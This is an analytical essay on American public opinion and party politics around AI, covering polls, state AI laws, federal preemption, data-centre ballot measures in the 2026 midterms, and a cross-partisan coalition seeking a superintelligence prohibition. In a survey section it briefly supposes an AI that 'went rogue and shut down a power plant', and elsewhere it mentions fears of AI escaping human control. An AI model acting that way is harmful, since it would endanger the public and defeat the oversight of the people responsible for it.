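Democrats and Republicans mostly agree on whether AI is good or bad, but disagree much more on what the government should do about it. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* found the same pattern among local politicians, whose party affected which policies they supported more than it affected what they expected from AI.

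The environment and jobs are partial exceptions, because the parties disagree about the harm itself. Democrats and Republicans had argued about pollution for decades before either had an opinion on AI, and Democrats may have added AI to a list of things that damage the environment. But even on jobs, the parties want much the same thing. In the AP-NORC poll, most Democrats and most Republicans said the government should prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Republicans put more weight than Democrats on economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats put more on limiting environmental damage.

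Neither party has persuaded the public that it would handle AI well. About four in ten Americans told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party on AI. Only about half of each party's own supporters thought their side was better equipped to deal with it, and roughly three in ten said neither side was. Far fewer people would be so unsure about their own party on an issue such as abortion or gun control.

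### Trust in whoever is in office

In March 2025, two months after Trump's inauguration, Pew asked 3,605 adults whether they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. As the table shows, Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to say yes. Pew also asked about the European Union, which 54% of Democrats and a third of Republicans trusted to regulate AI effectively. Democrats were more likely to trust the European Union than the United States.

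This suggests that trust in a regulator depends partly on which party controls it. Democrats didn't distrust the European Union, so they evidently don't distrust regulators in general. But Pew Research Center gives no figures for the same question under Biden, so we can't tell whether the parties' positions reversed when the presidency changed hands.

The difference in trust may also come from different ideas of what effective regulation is, rather than from party loyalty. The European Union has a strict AI law, while the Trump administration wants few rules. People who think effective regulation has to be strict will trust the EU, and those who think it means interfering as little as possible will trust the US government. If a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028 and Republicans lose their trust in the government before it has changed any AI rules, party loyalty will be the better explanation.

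Answers to the question about Harris show partisan loyalty more plainly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether she would have done a better or worse job than Trump on eight issues, including regulating AI. Its report *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) emphasises that AI regulation divided the parties least. AI regulation also had the largest share of people (24%) who thought Harris would have done about the same.

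Both statements are true, but they make AI sound less partisan than it is. Annenberg's spring figures show a 66-point gap on the cost of prescription drugs, only a point more than on AI regulation. The gaps on the economy, inflation and immigration were 75 or 76 points. Very few respondents can have known what Harris would have done about AI, so most must have answered based on their opinions of her and Trump. A question that names a politician can produce a partisan split on almost any subject, even one on which the parties' voters otherwise agree.

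### How a new issue acquires sides

In the early years, American politicians had no party line on AI to follow. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied how state legislators began to divide. They identify four triggers, each of which can turn a bill that both parties might have supported into a partisan one:

- **Problem definition.** Legislators from both parties will act against secret algorithms, but they split if the same bill is presented as a remedy for racial bias.
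- **Policy tools.** Republicans accept a duty to tell people about AI more readily than a duty to report to the government, which they see as bureaucracy.
- **Stakeholders.** When business groups testify on one side and civil rights groups on the other, legislators know which side they are on before they have read the bill.
- **Policy area.** A bill about AI in policing inherits the old argument about policing.

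Researchers emailed all 7,355 state legislators they had identified in December 2021, and 129 took part, a response rate of about 2%. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators. Of those who answered, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, and 73% considered its social and ethical risks a major concern (76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans). The parties differed more on how to regulate AI, with 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans preferring formal government regulation to a softer approach. On police use of AI, 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits.

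A survey of this size is better at finding disagreement than agreement. It included about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so the margin of error on a gap between them is up to

1.96 × √(0.25/43 + 0.25/84) = 18 points.

The gaps on formal regulation (29 points) and policing (33 points) are larger than that. The agreement on ethical risks is less certain, because the survey could easily have shown a 6-point gap even if the real one were 15 or 20 points. The legislators who answered this unsolicited survey about AI may also be more interested in regulating it than the 98% who didn't.

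Two Colorado laws illustrate what makes AI a partisan issue. One began as a 2021 bill on the use of AI to set insurance prices, which supporters presented as a measure against racial discrimination. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. Those who opposed it or demanded radical changes included ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce. No academics testified. The bill passed on a party-line vote.

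A year later, the same state restricted the use of facial recognition by police and schools. This law was tougher, since it temporarily stopped them from acquiring more of the technology, yet it won votes from Republicans, including some who had spoken against regulating AI in insurance. Discrimination was now only one of several concerns. Six academics supported the bill, while its only two opponents at the hearings came from an industry association and Clearview AI, a facial recognition company with little lobbying experience. The bill was also harder to treat as another argument about crime because it covered schools as well as police.

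The comparison is useful because the state was the same and only a year had passed. But the problem, the witnesses and the policy area all changed together, so we can't tell which mattered most. Republicans may also dislike limits on private business more than limits on government, and might have voted the same way whoever testified.

Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some of the early agreement was shallow. In 2019 Illinois, with support from both parties, required employers to tell job applicants if AI would analyse their video interviews and to get their consent. Two years later, a small group of Republicans voted against an amendment that required some of these employers to report the race and ethnicity of the people they interviewed and hired, even though it contained no penalties. Democrats may have seen the first law as a step towards stricter ones, while Republicans may have seen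 it as a way to avoid them.

Jacobson and colleagues included only bills that became law. Partisan fights may have stopped many of the others from passing, in which case the early years were less harmonious than they seem. But Democratic and Republican local officials did move closer together at about the same time. Between 2022 and 2023, support for regulating AI rose from 75% to 84% among Democratic officials and from 43% to 68% among Republicans, which narrowed the gap from 32 points to 16. Growing attention to AI after the release of ChatGPT therefore brought the parties closer at first, but they had more to disagree about once their leaders took sides.

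### Cues from party leaders

Most voters never hear about committee hearings in Colorado. They are more likely to learn their party's position from an elite cue, a signal from a party leader or other prominent figure. Vice-President JD Vance gave one at an international summit in Paris in February 2025, when he said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. The administration also removed "safety" from the name of the government's AI Safety Institute. Trump called fear of AI a hoax. He also said that communities which rejected data centres would end up "backwards and poor", according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).

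Cues alone don't explain Republicans' views on data centres. They should have made Republicans keener, but the share who opposed a data centre in their own area rose from 39% to 54% in the four months between the two Annenberg waves. Among Democrats, it rose from 57% to 69%. Since 93% of those in the first wave also took part in the second, these increases reflect people changing their minds rather than a different set of respondents.

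The most likely reason is that people know about their electricity bills without hearing from a president. Experiments have found that party endorsements influence people less when they have information about a policy, and residents of a town with a planned data centre have plenty. Hardly anyone has similar knowledge of whether AI could escape human control, so party cues should have more influence on opinion about that. Republicans' concern about AI fell 9 points between 2023 and 2025, which may be an example, although they might also have become less worried as they got used to the technology.

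Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues argue in *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* that leaders can only build on beliefs people already have. They surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about how AI would affect prices, product quality and jobs, and in particular whether it would help workers or replace them. Latent class analysis, a statistical method that sorts people by the pattern of their answers rather than by age or income, identified four groups.

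One group expects AI to make workers more productive and products cheaper. People at the other extreme think companies will use it to get rid of staff and customers will be worse off too. These beliefs predict what people want from the government. The optimists favour help in adapting, such as retraining and support for people who change industries, while those who feel threatened want to prevent the job losses through regulation or even bans on some uses of AI. Dolan explains that the groups also tend to follow existing party preferences, which would make it easy for a politician to turn them into a voting bloc.

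The survey can't show whether the beliefs or the party preference came first, but it helps explain why people make different political demands about the same technology. A Democrat and a Republican who both think AI is dangerous may want the government to do opposite things about it if one expects to be replaced and the other expects China to win.

### Preemption and rival political committees

The first big fight in Congress over AI was about preemption, a federal measure that stops states from making their own AI laws, and it did not follow party lines. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have prevented states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. In December, Trump tried to achieve something similar without Congress by signing an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge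 state AI laws in court.

Republicans are divided over whether federal law should preempt state AI laws, because they tend to dislike regulation but also tend to think that Washington should leave the states alone. The first view is a reason to stop California from regulating AI, and the second is a reason to let it. Technology companies argue that fifty different sets of rules would be unworkable. Opponents of preemption reply that Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, so blocking the states would leave many uses of AI without specific rules.

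Both sides can cite public opinion. In the first Annenberg wave, 52% of respondents wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI, 15% wanted the states to, and 33% were not sure. Republicans were no more likely than Democrats to prefer the states. But these answers don't show support for preemption, because someone who wants Congress to take the lead may still want their state to act while Congress does nothing.

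The AI industry has also funded election campaigns. In August 2025 investors and executives, including Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started the political committee Leading the Future with more than $100 million. It backs candidates who want light national rules. A rival organisation, Public First Action, backs candidates who want stronger safeguards and has received $20 million from Anthropic. Both have supported Democrats and Republicans, which makes sense for donors who want their preferred rules whichever party controls Congress. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that AI companies spent millions on candidates from both parties in Ohio.

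Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that pro-AI committees struggled to turn their spending into victories. But the results are a poor measure of the spending's effect, because a committee that supported Republicans in a bad year for Republicans would have lost many races anyway.

Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) puts Elon Musk's election spending at $474 million, the most any individual has given in a single election cycle. He supported Republicans and conservative groups as well as candidates who favoured AI, so not all of this money counts as spending on AI policy.

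### Data centres on the ballot

The midterms on 3 November 2026 were the first national elections in which AI was a prominent issue, mostly because of data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI and other online services. Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures, and National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that they favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, a town of fewer than a thousand people in North Dakota, which rejected an extra review of large industrial projects. (Other trackers counted up to 47 measures, with nearly the same result.)

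Only some of these measures were bans. Urbana and Hubbard in Ohio banned data centres outright, with 76% and 77% of the vote, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. Many others were narrower. Some applied only to centres using more than 25 megawatts, and some only paused construction for 180 days. In Grove City, Ohio, campaigners wrote an amendment about "heavy industrial development" and deliberately mentioned data centres only once, in a list of examples.

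The results come from a small and unusual part of the country, so they are not a measure of national opinion. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures, in 18 municipalities, according to WVXU's *From Trenton to Grove City, data centers are on Ohio ballots* (2026). The state has more than 200 data centres planned or under construction. In *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, Slade, Stockton and colleagues counted only 265,967 votes nationally on local measures, 77% of them for restrictions.

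Places where angry residents have collected enough signatures to force a vote on data centres are not typical even of Ohio. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports 79% support for a ban on large centres in Sunbury, 80% for one in Trenton and 87% for restrictions in Perry. A statewide poll by Ohio Northern University in October found much smaller majorities, with 55% of adults against data centres in their communities and 57% in favour of legal restrictions and limits on power use.

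National polls are therefore a better guide to how the parties differ. In an August survey of 1,000 adults by academic survey researchers, published by Talking Points Memo (2026), 65% opposed building data centres in their communities, including 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans. Annenberg's figures from the early summer are similar.

These votes are weak evidence that people fear AI itself. When the researchers asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned environmental damage, 15% mentioned noise and other effects on their quality of life, and 10% mentioned the cost of electricity and water. Only 13% expressed a general distrust of AI or the industry. In the Annenberg surveys, opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points between the spring and the summer, while the share of people who expected AI to be bad for the country fell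 slightly. People who think that AI does more harm than good are more likely to oppose data centres, but someone who votes to protect the local water supply may have no view on superintelligence.

The four triggers help to explain why Republicans and Democrats could both vote for these limits. Few people in either party want to pay more for electricity, so the problem wasn't clearly associated with one side. The limits were decided by votes on local land use, which give power to residents rather than to a federal agency. The opponents were very rich companies from elsewhere. A national policy could be more divisive. Amy Acton, the Democrat who won the race for governor of Ohio, wants to allow new data centres only if companies pay all the utility costs and employ only union labour. Unions have divided the parties for about a century, and a Republican who voted for his town's limit on data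 centres might well oppose her plan.

### How much AI affected the midterms

Democrats won control of Congress, and many of their candidates had campaigned against data centres. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called the Republican senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and took his seat by 50% to 45.1%. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised an immediate halt to new data centres and won the governorship, which no Democrat had held for 31 years.

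Slade and colleagues, of the campaigning news outlet More Perfect Union, count at least 47 winning candidates for Congress who supported a national moratorium on data centres, 17 of whom took seats from Republicans. Their list leaves out candidates who supported a moratorium and lost, and doesn't show how well other Democrats did in similar places. Since Democrats gained seats across the country, many of the 17 might have won without mentioning data centres.

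Exit polls show that voters cared about the issue. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters in the network's exit poll, though not the most important one. In an NBC exit poll, 56% said the same of AI and data centres together. These answers probably overstate the issue's effect on votes, because voters could call any number of issues a major factor, and it is easier to say an issue matters than to change one's vote over it. Most Republicans in the CBS poll opposed a data centre in their own area and voted Republican anyway.

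The researchers behind the August survey found that 48% of people who opposed data centres intended to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House, compared with 25% for the Republican. Much of this lead would exist even if data centres had not changed a single vote, because Democrats are more likely to oppose them in the first place. Suppose that there are equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and that everyone votes for their own party. With opposition at 76% and 52%, the Democratic share of the opponents' votes would be

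76 / (76 + 52) = 59%.

Opponents would then favour Democrats by 59% to 41%, a lead of 18 or 19 points, not far below the 23 points in the survey. Opponents were still more likely to support Democrats after the researchers adjusted for party, ideology and demographic traits, but this doesn't show that data centres caused the difference. Voters who were angry about the cost of living, for example, had a reason to oppose data centres and a separate reason to punish the party in power.

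Issues other than AI could be enough to explain a large Democratic victory. The CBS News (2026) analysis of the whole election found that people who thought the economy was bad voted for Democrats, and that most voters thought Trump's tariffs had hurt the economy, his immigration enforcement had gone too far and his military action against Iran was a mistake. According to Scripps News' *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory*, 98% of voters for Democratic House candidates disapproved of Trump's presidency. The AP Voter Poll, a survey of more than 100,000 people, found big shifts towards Democrats among young, Hispanic and poorer voters. WHYY's *Democrats won back support from 5 key groups that shifted toward Trump* (2026) links these shifts to inflation and opposition to Trump.

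AI and the cost of living can't be completely separated as issues, because data centres had become part of the argument about electricity prices. Trump evidently saw the danger. Before the election he persuaded technology companies to sign a "ratepayer protection pledge" to cover their own costs, as Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports, and many Republican candidates stopped defending unrestricted construction. If Republicans lost more support in areas with planned data centres than elsewhere, after allowing for the local economy and the quality of the candidates, that would be good evidence that the issue turned voters against them, though not that those voters feared AI.

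## Where distrust unites left, right and religious groups

Neighbours who vote against a data centre share a power grid, whatever their party, but some of the national campaigners against AI companies have much less in common. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, signed a statement on superintelligence in October 2025 and a longer declaration on AI in March 2026. Evangelical leaders and prominent AI researchers also signed both, and unions signed the second.

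### One demand, several fears

Economic populists in both parties fear that AI will concentrate wealth and power. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, says that AI works against "the working man". In *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, Nguyen (2026) quotes a similar complaint from Alan Minsky, who runs Progressive Democrats of America, which urged Bernie Sanders to run for president. Minsky complains about the "maldistribution of wealth" and about Altman and Musk's contempt for ordinary people.

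Unions have reason to fear that employers will replace their members with AI, but they have other concerns too. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, spoke to Nguyen about child safety and guardrails for AI in schools. Religious leaders mostly object that AI could degrade human dignity. AI safety advocates fear that people will lose control of it.

These fears call for different remedies. The groups can make the same demand today because nobody has proved that they can build a superintelligence that always obeys its owner. If researchers did prove it, safety advocates would lose one of their main objections. A populist might become more worried, because such a system would make its owner extraordinarily powerful. Unions would still expect job losses, and a Christian who thinks people shouldn't try to build godlike machines would still object.

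### Catholic and evangelical objections

Pope Francis warned that thinking machines could serve the temptation to become "like God without God". His successor, Leo XIV, took up AI soon after his election in May 2025. Business Report (2025) quotes him on the challenges it poses to "human dignity, justice and labour". A year later Leo published an encyclical (a formal letter on Church teaching), *Magnifica Humanitas*. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* (2026), he asks in it which groups stand to gain from AI, a question that economic populists ask too.

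American evangelical leaders wrote to Trump about AI in the same month as Leo's election. Time's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* reports that they wanted tools that cure diseases, but "not autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". Of the two main signatories, Johnnie Moore had served on Trump's evangelical board during his first campaign, and Samuel Rodriguez had spoken at his first inauguration. In the letter, which appears on a Future of Life Institute website as *Christianity in the Age of AI*, the leaders offer to help Trump "make America great", so conservative Christians could oppose superintelligence without opposing him.

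Besides his practical objection, Moore had a religious one that better engineering would not resolve. He told Business Report that it was "very perilous when individuals assume for themselves godlike powers" and make decisions for everyone else.

The Future of Life Institute probably influenced the wording, since Moore used the same sentence about smarter-than-human machines when he signed its statement in October. But churches became interested in AI without the institute's prompting, though some people suspect that safety groups use them to carry their message. The Southern Baptist Convention's 2023 resolution, *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*, cites a 2019 evangelical statement that had already called for humane use of AI on grounds of human dignity.

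Religious and safety arguments can also conflict. *The Vatican Just Outmaneuvered Washington on AI*, a commentary from the think tank CSIS, favorably contrasts the Vatican's approach with that of Washington, which it portrays as obsessed with "science fiction" about rogue AI. Someone who admires Pope Leo for that reason would be a poor ally for campaigners whose main fear is human extinction.

### The statement on superintelligence

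The Future of Life Institute released the first of the two joint documents on 22 October 2025, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports. The one-sentence document calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that "it will be done safely and controllably". The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

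More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists some of the best-known signatories and quotes their widely varying reasons. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, saw a threat to the foundations of "our common humanity". The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about companies that "groom our kids" and make money from advertising. Walter Kim, who heads the National Association of Evangelicals, wanted moral limits on a technology that could relieve suffering.

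The sentence leaves out almost everything a law would need. It doesn't specify who would decide whether scientists agree, how much public support is enough, who would enforce the prohibition or what to do about a country that refused. It sets no technical limit, such as a cap on computing power, that an inspector could check a company against. Fewer people would probably have signed if it had settled any of these points.

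The signatories disagree about what they signed. Stuart Russell, the computer scientist, told the institute that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". The wording allows both readings, because people who expect researchers to meet the two conditions can see the prohibition as a safety test, while those who think researchers never will can see it as permanent.

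In an American poll that the institute published at the same time, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, claimed that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have based this on the 5% who supported the current unregulated development. The other 95% may have included people with no opinion and people who would accept a race under some rules, so 64% is the better measure of support for the statement.

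### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In early January 2026 the same institute brought about 90 people to a hotel in New Orleans. According to Nguyen, they didn't know who else was coming until they entered the room, where church leaders and conservative academics sat next to trade unionists. The organisers deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry, although Altman, Musk and Hassabis had endorsed the institute's principles for AI research in 2017. Emilia Javorsky of the institute told Nguyen that companies' views tend to dominate any meeting they attend because of their size and money.

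The result, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), came out on 4 March. It contains 33 principles, grouped into five themes: human control over AI, the danger of concentrated power, the protection of childhood and human relationships, personal freedom, and the legal responsibility of AI companies. (Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) gives the number as 34.)

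The text addresses fears specific to each group. Populists get principles against AI monopolies and government bailouts. Unions get a demand that decisions about AI's role in changing work have democratic support. Religious groups get protection for families and faith communities, and a refusal to give AI legal personhood. Safety advocates get an off-switch for powerful systems and a rule against designs that can improve themselves without human control.

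Some principles are much more specific than anything in the October statement. Companies would have to test chatbots before release for their effect on suicidal thoughts, and label AI-generated content that people could mistake for human work. Executives could face criminal penalties if their systems caused catastrophic harm.

The declaration also repeats the October statement's demand for a prohibition on superintelligence, but it requires consensus only that superintelligence *can* be done safely, not that it *will* be. This condition is easier to satisfy, because scientists might agree that a safe method exists and still doubt that a company in a hurry would use it.

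The principles do not mention taxes, treaties, preemption or data centres. One says that people should share broadly in the prosperity AI creates, but not whether this should happen through wages, taxes or ownership. A progressive Democrat and a conservative family campaigner can both support that goal, but they would probably disagree about any particular tax. The omission of preemption is more surprising, because at least two signatories, the Institute for Family Studies and PauseAI, oppose it. Participants met on condition that nobody would reveal who had said what, so outsiders can't tell whether the organisers avoided these subjects or nobody raised them.

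According to Nguyen, even the least popular principle won the approval of 94% of those present, but the institute had chosen who attended. Some of the support is also narrower than it looks. The institute at first listed the AFL-CIO, America's largest union federation, as a signatory, then corrected this to the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body. The Project Liberty Institute signed but noted that the provisions on liability and competition needed more work.

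The institute again relies on its own polling as evidence of wider support. Its *New Poll* (2026) asked 1,004 likely voters in February to choose between pairs of opposing statements. Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, reports that 83% chose "Humanity must remain in control of AI". Few politicians would campaign against this principle, so agreement with it reveals little about which laws people would accept. The 69% support for prohibiting superintelligence until someone proves it safe is more informative, because that policy would have a clear downside if the technology turned out to be beneficial.

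### What voters think of the competing arguments

The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that signed the declaration, surveyed voters two months before the declaration came out. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports the views of almost 6,200 Americans, many of them from five Republican states and Michigan. Of the voters surveyed, 36% saw AI as "a big threat", 35% as "concerning", 21% as "intriguing" and 8% as "exciting".

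Respondents read five quotations in random order, without the speakers' names.

| Speaker | Claim | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
| Josh Hawley | AI works against the working man and for a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman | Scientific progress from AI will make life vastly better | 38% |
| David Sacks | America must cut red tape so that its AI companies win | 35% |
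| Marc Andreessen | AI may be civilisation's best creation, and developing it is a moral duty | 32% |

Andreessen's quotation divided people most, with 31% disagreeing. Only 18% disagreed with Altman's and 21% with Sacks's, and 44% took neither side on Altman's, the same share as on Sacks's.

Toscano and Stone hid the speakers' names so that opinions of them would not affect the answers. The survey therefore can't show whether Republicans would agree with Hawley more if they knew he was the speaker, or whether Catholics defer to the Pope on AI. The report also gives no results by religion. The closest is a list of parents' worries, in which 38% were worried about AI's effect on their children's job prospects and 26% about passing on religious practice.

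The quotations are about different things, so the ranking also doesn't show that voters prefer Leo's whole outlook to Andreessen's. Leo asks developers to behave morally, which an enthusiastic AI engineer could agree with. Andreessen claims both that AI is as important as electricity and that there is a moral duty to spread it, and someone might accept the first claim but reject the second. Hawley's result is more informative because he attacks AI outright, and more people agreed with him than with any of the three optimists.

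Answers to the survey's questions about punishment support the idea of a broad alliance. Toscano and Stone asked whether companies should face major fines or penalties in five situations. Support was 70% if an AI convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide, 70% if it gave instructions to a terrorist and 69% if it went rogue and shut down a power plant. Voters seem as willing to punish the harm parents fear as the harm safety advocates fear. But 43% also wanted major penalties if a chatbot gave a student wrong answers, which suggests that some respondents would support almost any penalty for an AI company.

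### The experiment on candidates

Toscano and Stone also tested whether a candidate's position on AI affects how people say they will vote. They told each respondent about one candidate for Congress in the respondent's district, and randomly varied the candidate's party and position. The candidate supported either making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state regulation of AI, or speeding up permits for power generation for data centres. Respondents then said whether this would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

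Supporting liability helped candidates with both Trump and Harris voters. In the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, voters on both sides reacted badly to Republican candidates who supported limits on state regulation, which amount to preemption. In the states where he did worst, Republican voters preferred Republican candidates who supported such limits. Supporting faster permits put off Democrats but made little difference to Republicans nationally.

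Respondents were assigned a candidate at random, so differences in support between the positions are unlikely to come from differences between the people who read about them. But each respondent considered one candidate with no opponent, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone would switch parties, though Toscano and Stone infer this about Trump voters in Republican states. A Republican can be "less likely" to support a candidate who favours preemption and still vote for him over any Democrat. A better test would ask respondents to choose between two candidates who differed on AI as well as on taxes and immigration.

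The choice of positions also matters. Protecting children is one of the most popular reasons for regulation, and the description of preemption left out the usual argument for it, that fifty sets of state rules are hard to follow. Toscano and Stone conclude that there are "absolutely no pro-AI positions that are winners", which is hard to reconcile with their finding about Republicans in Democratic states.

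The institute has publicly opposed preemption, and Toscano also signed the declaration. He and Stone argue that their wording was neutral, partly because several respondents complained that the survey favoured the AI industry. These complaints are weak evidence, since people who write angry comments are not typical respondents and nobody formally counted the comments. The interests behind the survey don't invalidate it, but they are a reason to give more weight to pollsters with no position on these laws.

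### Agreement at home, division abroad

Fox News (2026) published one such poll, conducted jointly by a Democratic and a Republican firm. On 15–18 May, the firms questioned 1,002 registered voters chosen at random from a national voter file. Protecting the public was the priority 80% chose for AI regulation, while 19% chose promoting innovation. Similar shares of Democrats (83%), independents (82%) and Republicans (77%) chose protecting the public.

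The same people did not agree on whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on regulation. Overall, 51% wanted it to coordinate and 49% wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, while six in ten Republicans favoured acting alone. In a sample of this size, a gap of about 20 points is very unlikely to be due to chance.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to prohibit superintelligence. A purely American prohibition would leave companies elsewhere free to build it, which is why PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety group that wants a ban, both call for an international treaty. Many of the Republicans they need as allies would be reluctant to sign one. (The poll doesn't show what those Republicans want instead. Acting alone could mean strict American rules or a race to beat China.)

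Voters also differ from *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* on the industry's role. The declaration rejects industry self-regulation for highly autonomous systems, but in the Fox poll, 54% thought the technology industry should have a great deal of responsibility for regulating AI, slightly more than the 51% who said the same of the federal government. Some respondents may have meant only that companies should answer for the harm they cause, but the result should worry campaigners who assume that people who distrust AI companies want them to have no part in regulating AI.

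### A coalition or a list of signatures?

People who expect the alliance to last can point to its members' shared opponents. Weingarten described it to Nguyen as a strategic alliance of political adversaries. She argued that her union could press lawmakers about child safety on its own, but that lawmakers would be more nervous if churches and conservatives made the same demand. Members of such an alliance don't need a common philosophy, as senators showed in 2025 when those who opposed preemption for very different reasons all voted to remove the same provision.

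The alliance also has some organisation behind it. The Future of Life Institute planned to spend up to $8 million on an advertising campaign in five states. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, has directed state agencies to work with the institute to protect families from harmful chatbots. PauseAI's American branch welcomes interest from both DeSantis and Sanders.

Sceptics can point out that signing a declaration is easy, and that this one doesn't rank its 33 principles, so a legislator who can get only three into a bill has no guidance on which to choose. Nguyen found the next steps unclear, and the institute's charitable status prevents it from supporting candidates. Dispatches, which is sympathetic to the movement, describes opposition to AI as growing but "still marginal". Two leaders of the protest group Stop AI addressed an audience of five at one public talk in San Francisco.

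The most direct attempt so far to unite left and right against the AI companies went badly. A group called Humans First held a meeting for this purpose in a New York church hall in March 2026. The speakers included Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's programme, and one of the organisers was Jeremy Ornstein, who became known through the left-wing climate group Sunrise Movement. According to Spitfire News, the organisers mostly avoided divisive subjects and only briefly mentioned a Florida bill they supported, which would require parental permission for children to use companion chatbots.

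A month later, Humans First relaunched as an organisation for conservatives only, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026). Its new leader, Amy Kremer, had helped organise the rally before the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. She explained that left and right "operate in completely different ways".

Humans First had also faced attacks from the right. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reports that Sacks called it "a censorship power play". Other critics suspected that wealthy effective altruists had created a fake grassroots movement, because the group grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, whose early funding came from Moskovitz. Kremer replied that Moskovitz had given the center nothing for several years and that her group had taken no money from him. The funding is relevant to who chose the group's original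 aims, but it can't show that the conservatives who joined were insincere.

The split did not end all cooperation. In May more than 60 Trump supporters, including Bannon, asked the president in a Humans First letter to have the most powerful AI models examined and approved before release. Many safety advocates want much the same. Conservatives could ask for it more comfortably in their own terms and without campaigning alongside progressives, so separate campaigns for the same rule may last longer than a joint organisation.

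A bargain over preemption would be a harder test. According to Dispatches, Trump's plan of March 2026 paired an end to state regulation of AI with some protection for children and for communities facing higher electricity prices. Parents who fear chatbots might consider that a good deal, but groups that rely on state laws to restrain the most powerful systems would lose their main tool. The declaration demands protection for children but doesn't mention preemption, so its signatories could take opposite sides on such a bill without breaking any promise they made in New Orleans.

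## How warnings from AI companies are received

An AI company can test a new model months before anyone else sees it, so its staff are often the first to learn that the model is dangerous. They usually own shares in the company too, so the best-informed warnings the public will get come from people who profit from the product. The more likely the company would be to give such a warning even if there were no danger, the less the warning should change a listener's mind. That likelihood depends on what the company wants.

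### Four readings of a warning

Some people believe a company's warning is sincere. Others see it as an advertisement for the product's power, a bid for regulation that would shut out rivals, or an excuse for secrecy.

Someone can think a warning is sincere and still not trust the company. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes. But Karpf argues that this concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because Amodei isn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's IPO.

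Journalists and media critics often prefer to explain these warnings as advertising. Naureckas (2026), in *The AI Mythos*, quotes the writer Brian Phillips, who pointed out that the industry had previously called its products too dangerous to release. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, said in September 2026 that AI companies stressed security problems because they planned to sell security products. "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked, according to The Indian Express. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) makes a similar argument about system cards, the reports that companies publish on a model's training and failures. GPT-4's system card included an alarming story about the model but omitted the human prompts and interventions, which could make the model seem more independent than it was.

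If warnings are advertisements, they probably work better on investors than on the public. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* reports that only 26% of voters view AI positively, and that several AI chief executives privately fear a movement to ban it. A reputation for building something very powerful may still help a company raise money, and Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026. In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport calls such warnings "doom trolling" and says that companies could build and promote very useful products without them.

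David Sacks is the best-known person to accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, but critics who want stricter rules also suspect regulatory capture. Bode argues in *Selling You The End Of The World* that AI companies want rules that legalise their own surveillance and environmental damage and hinder smaller or foreign competitors.

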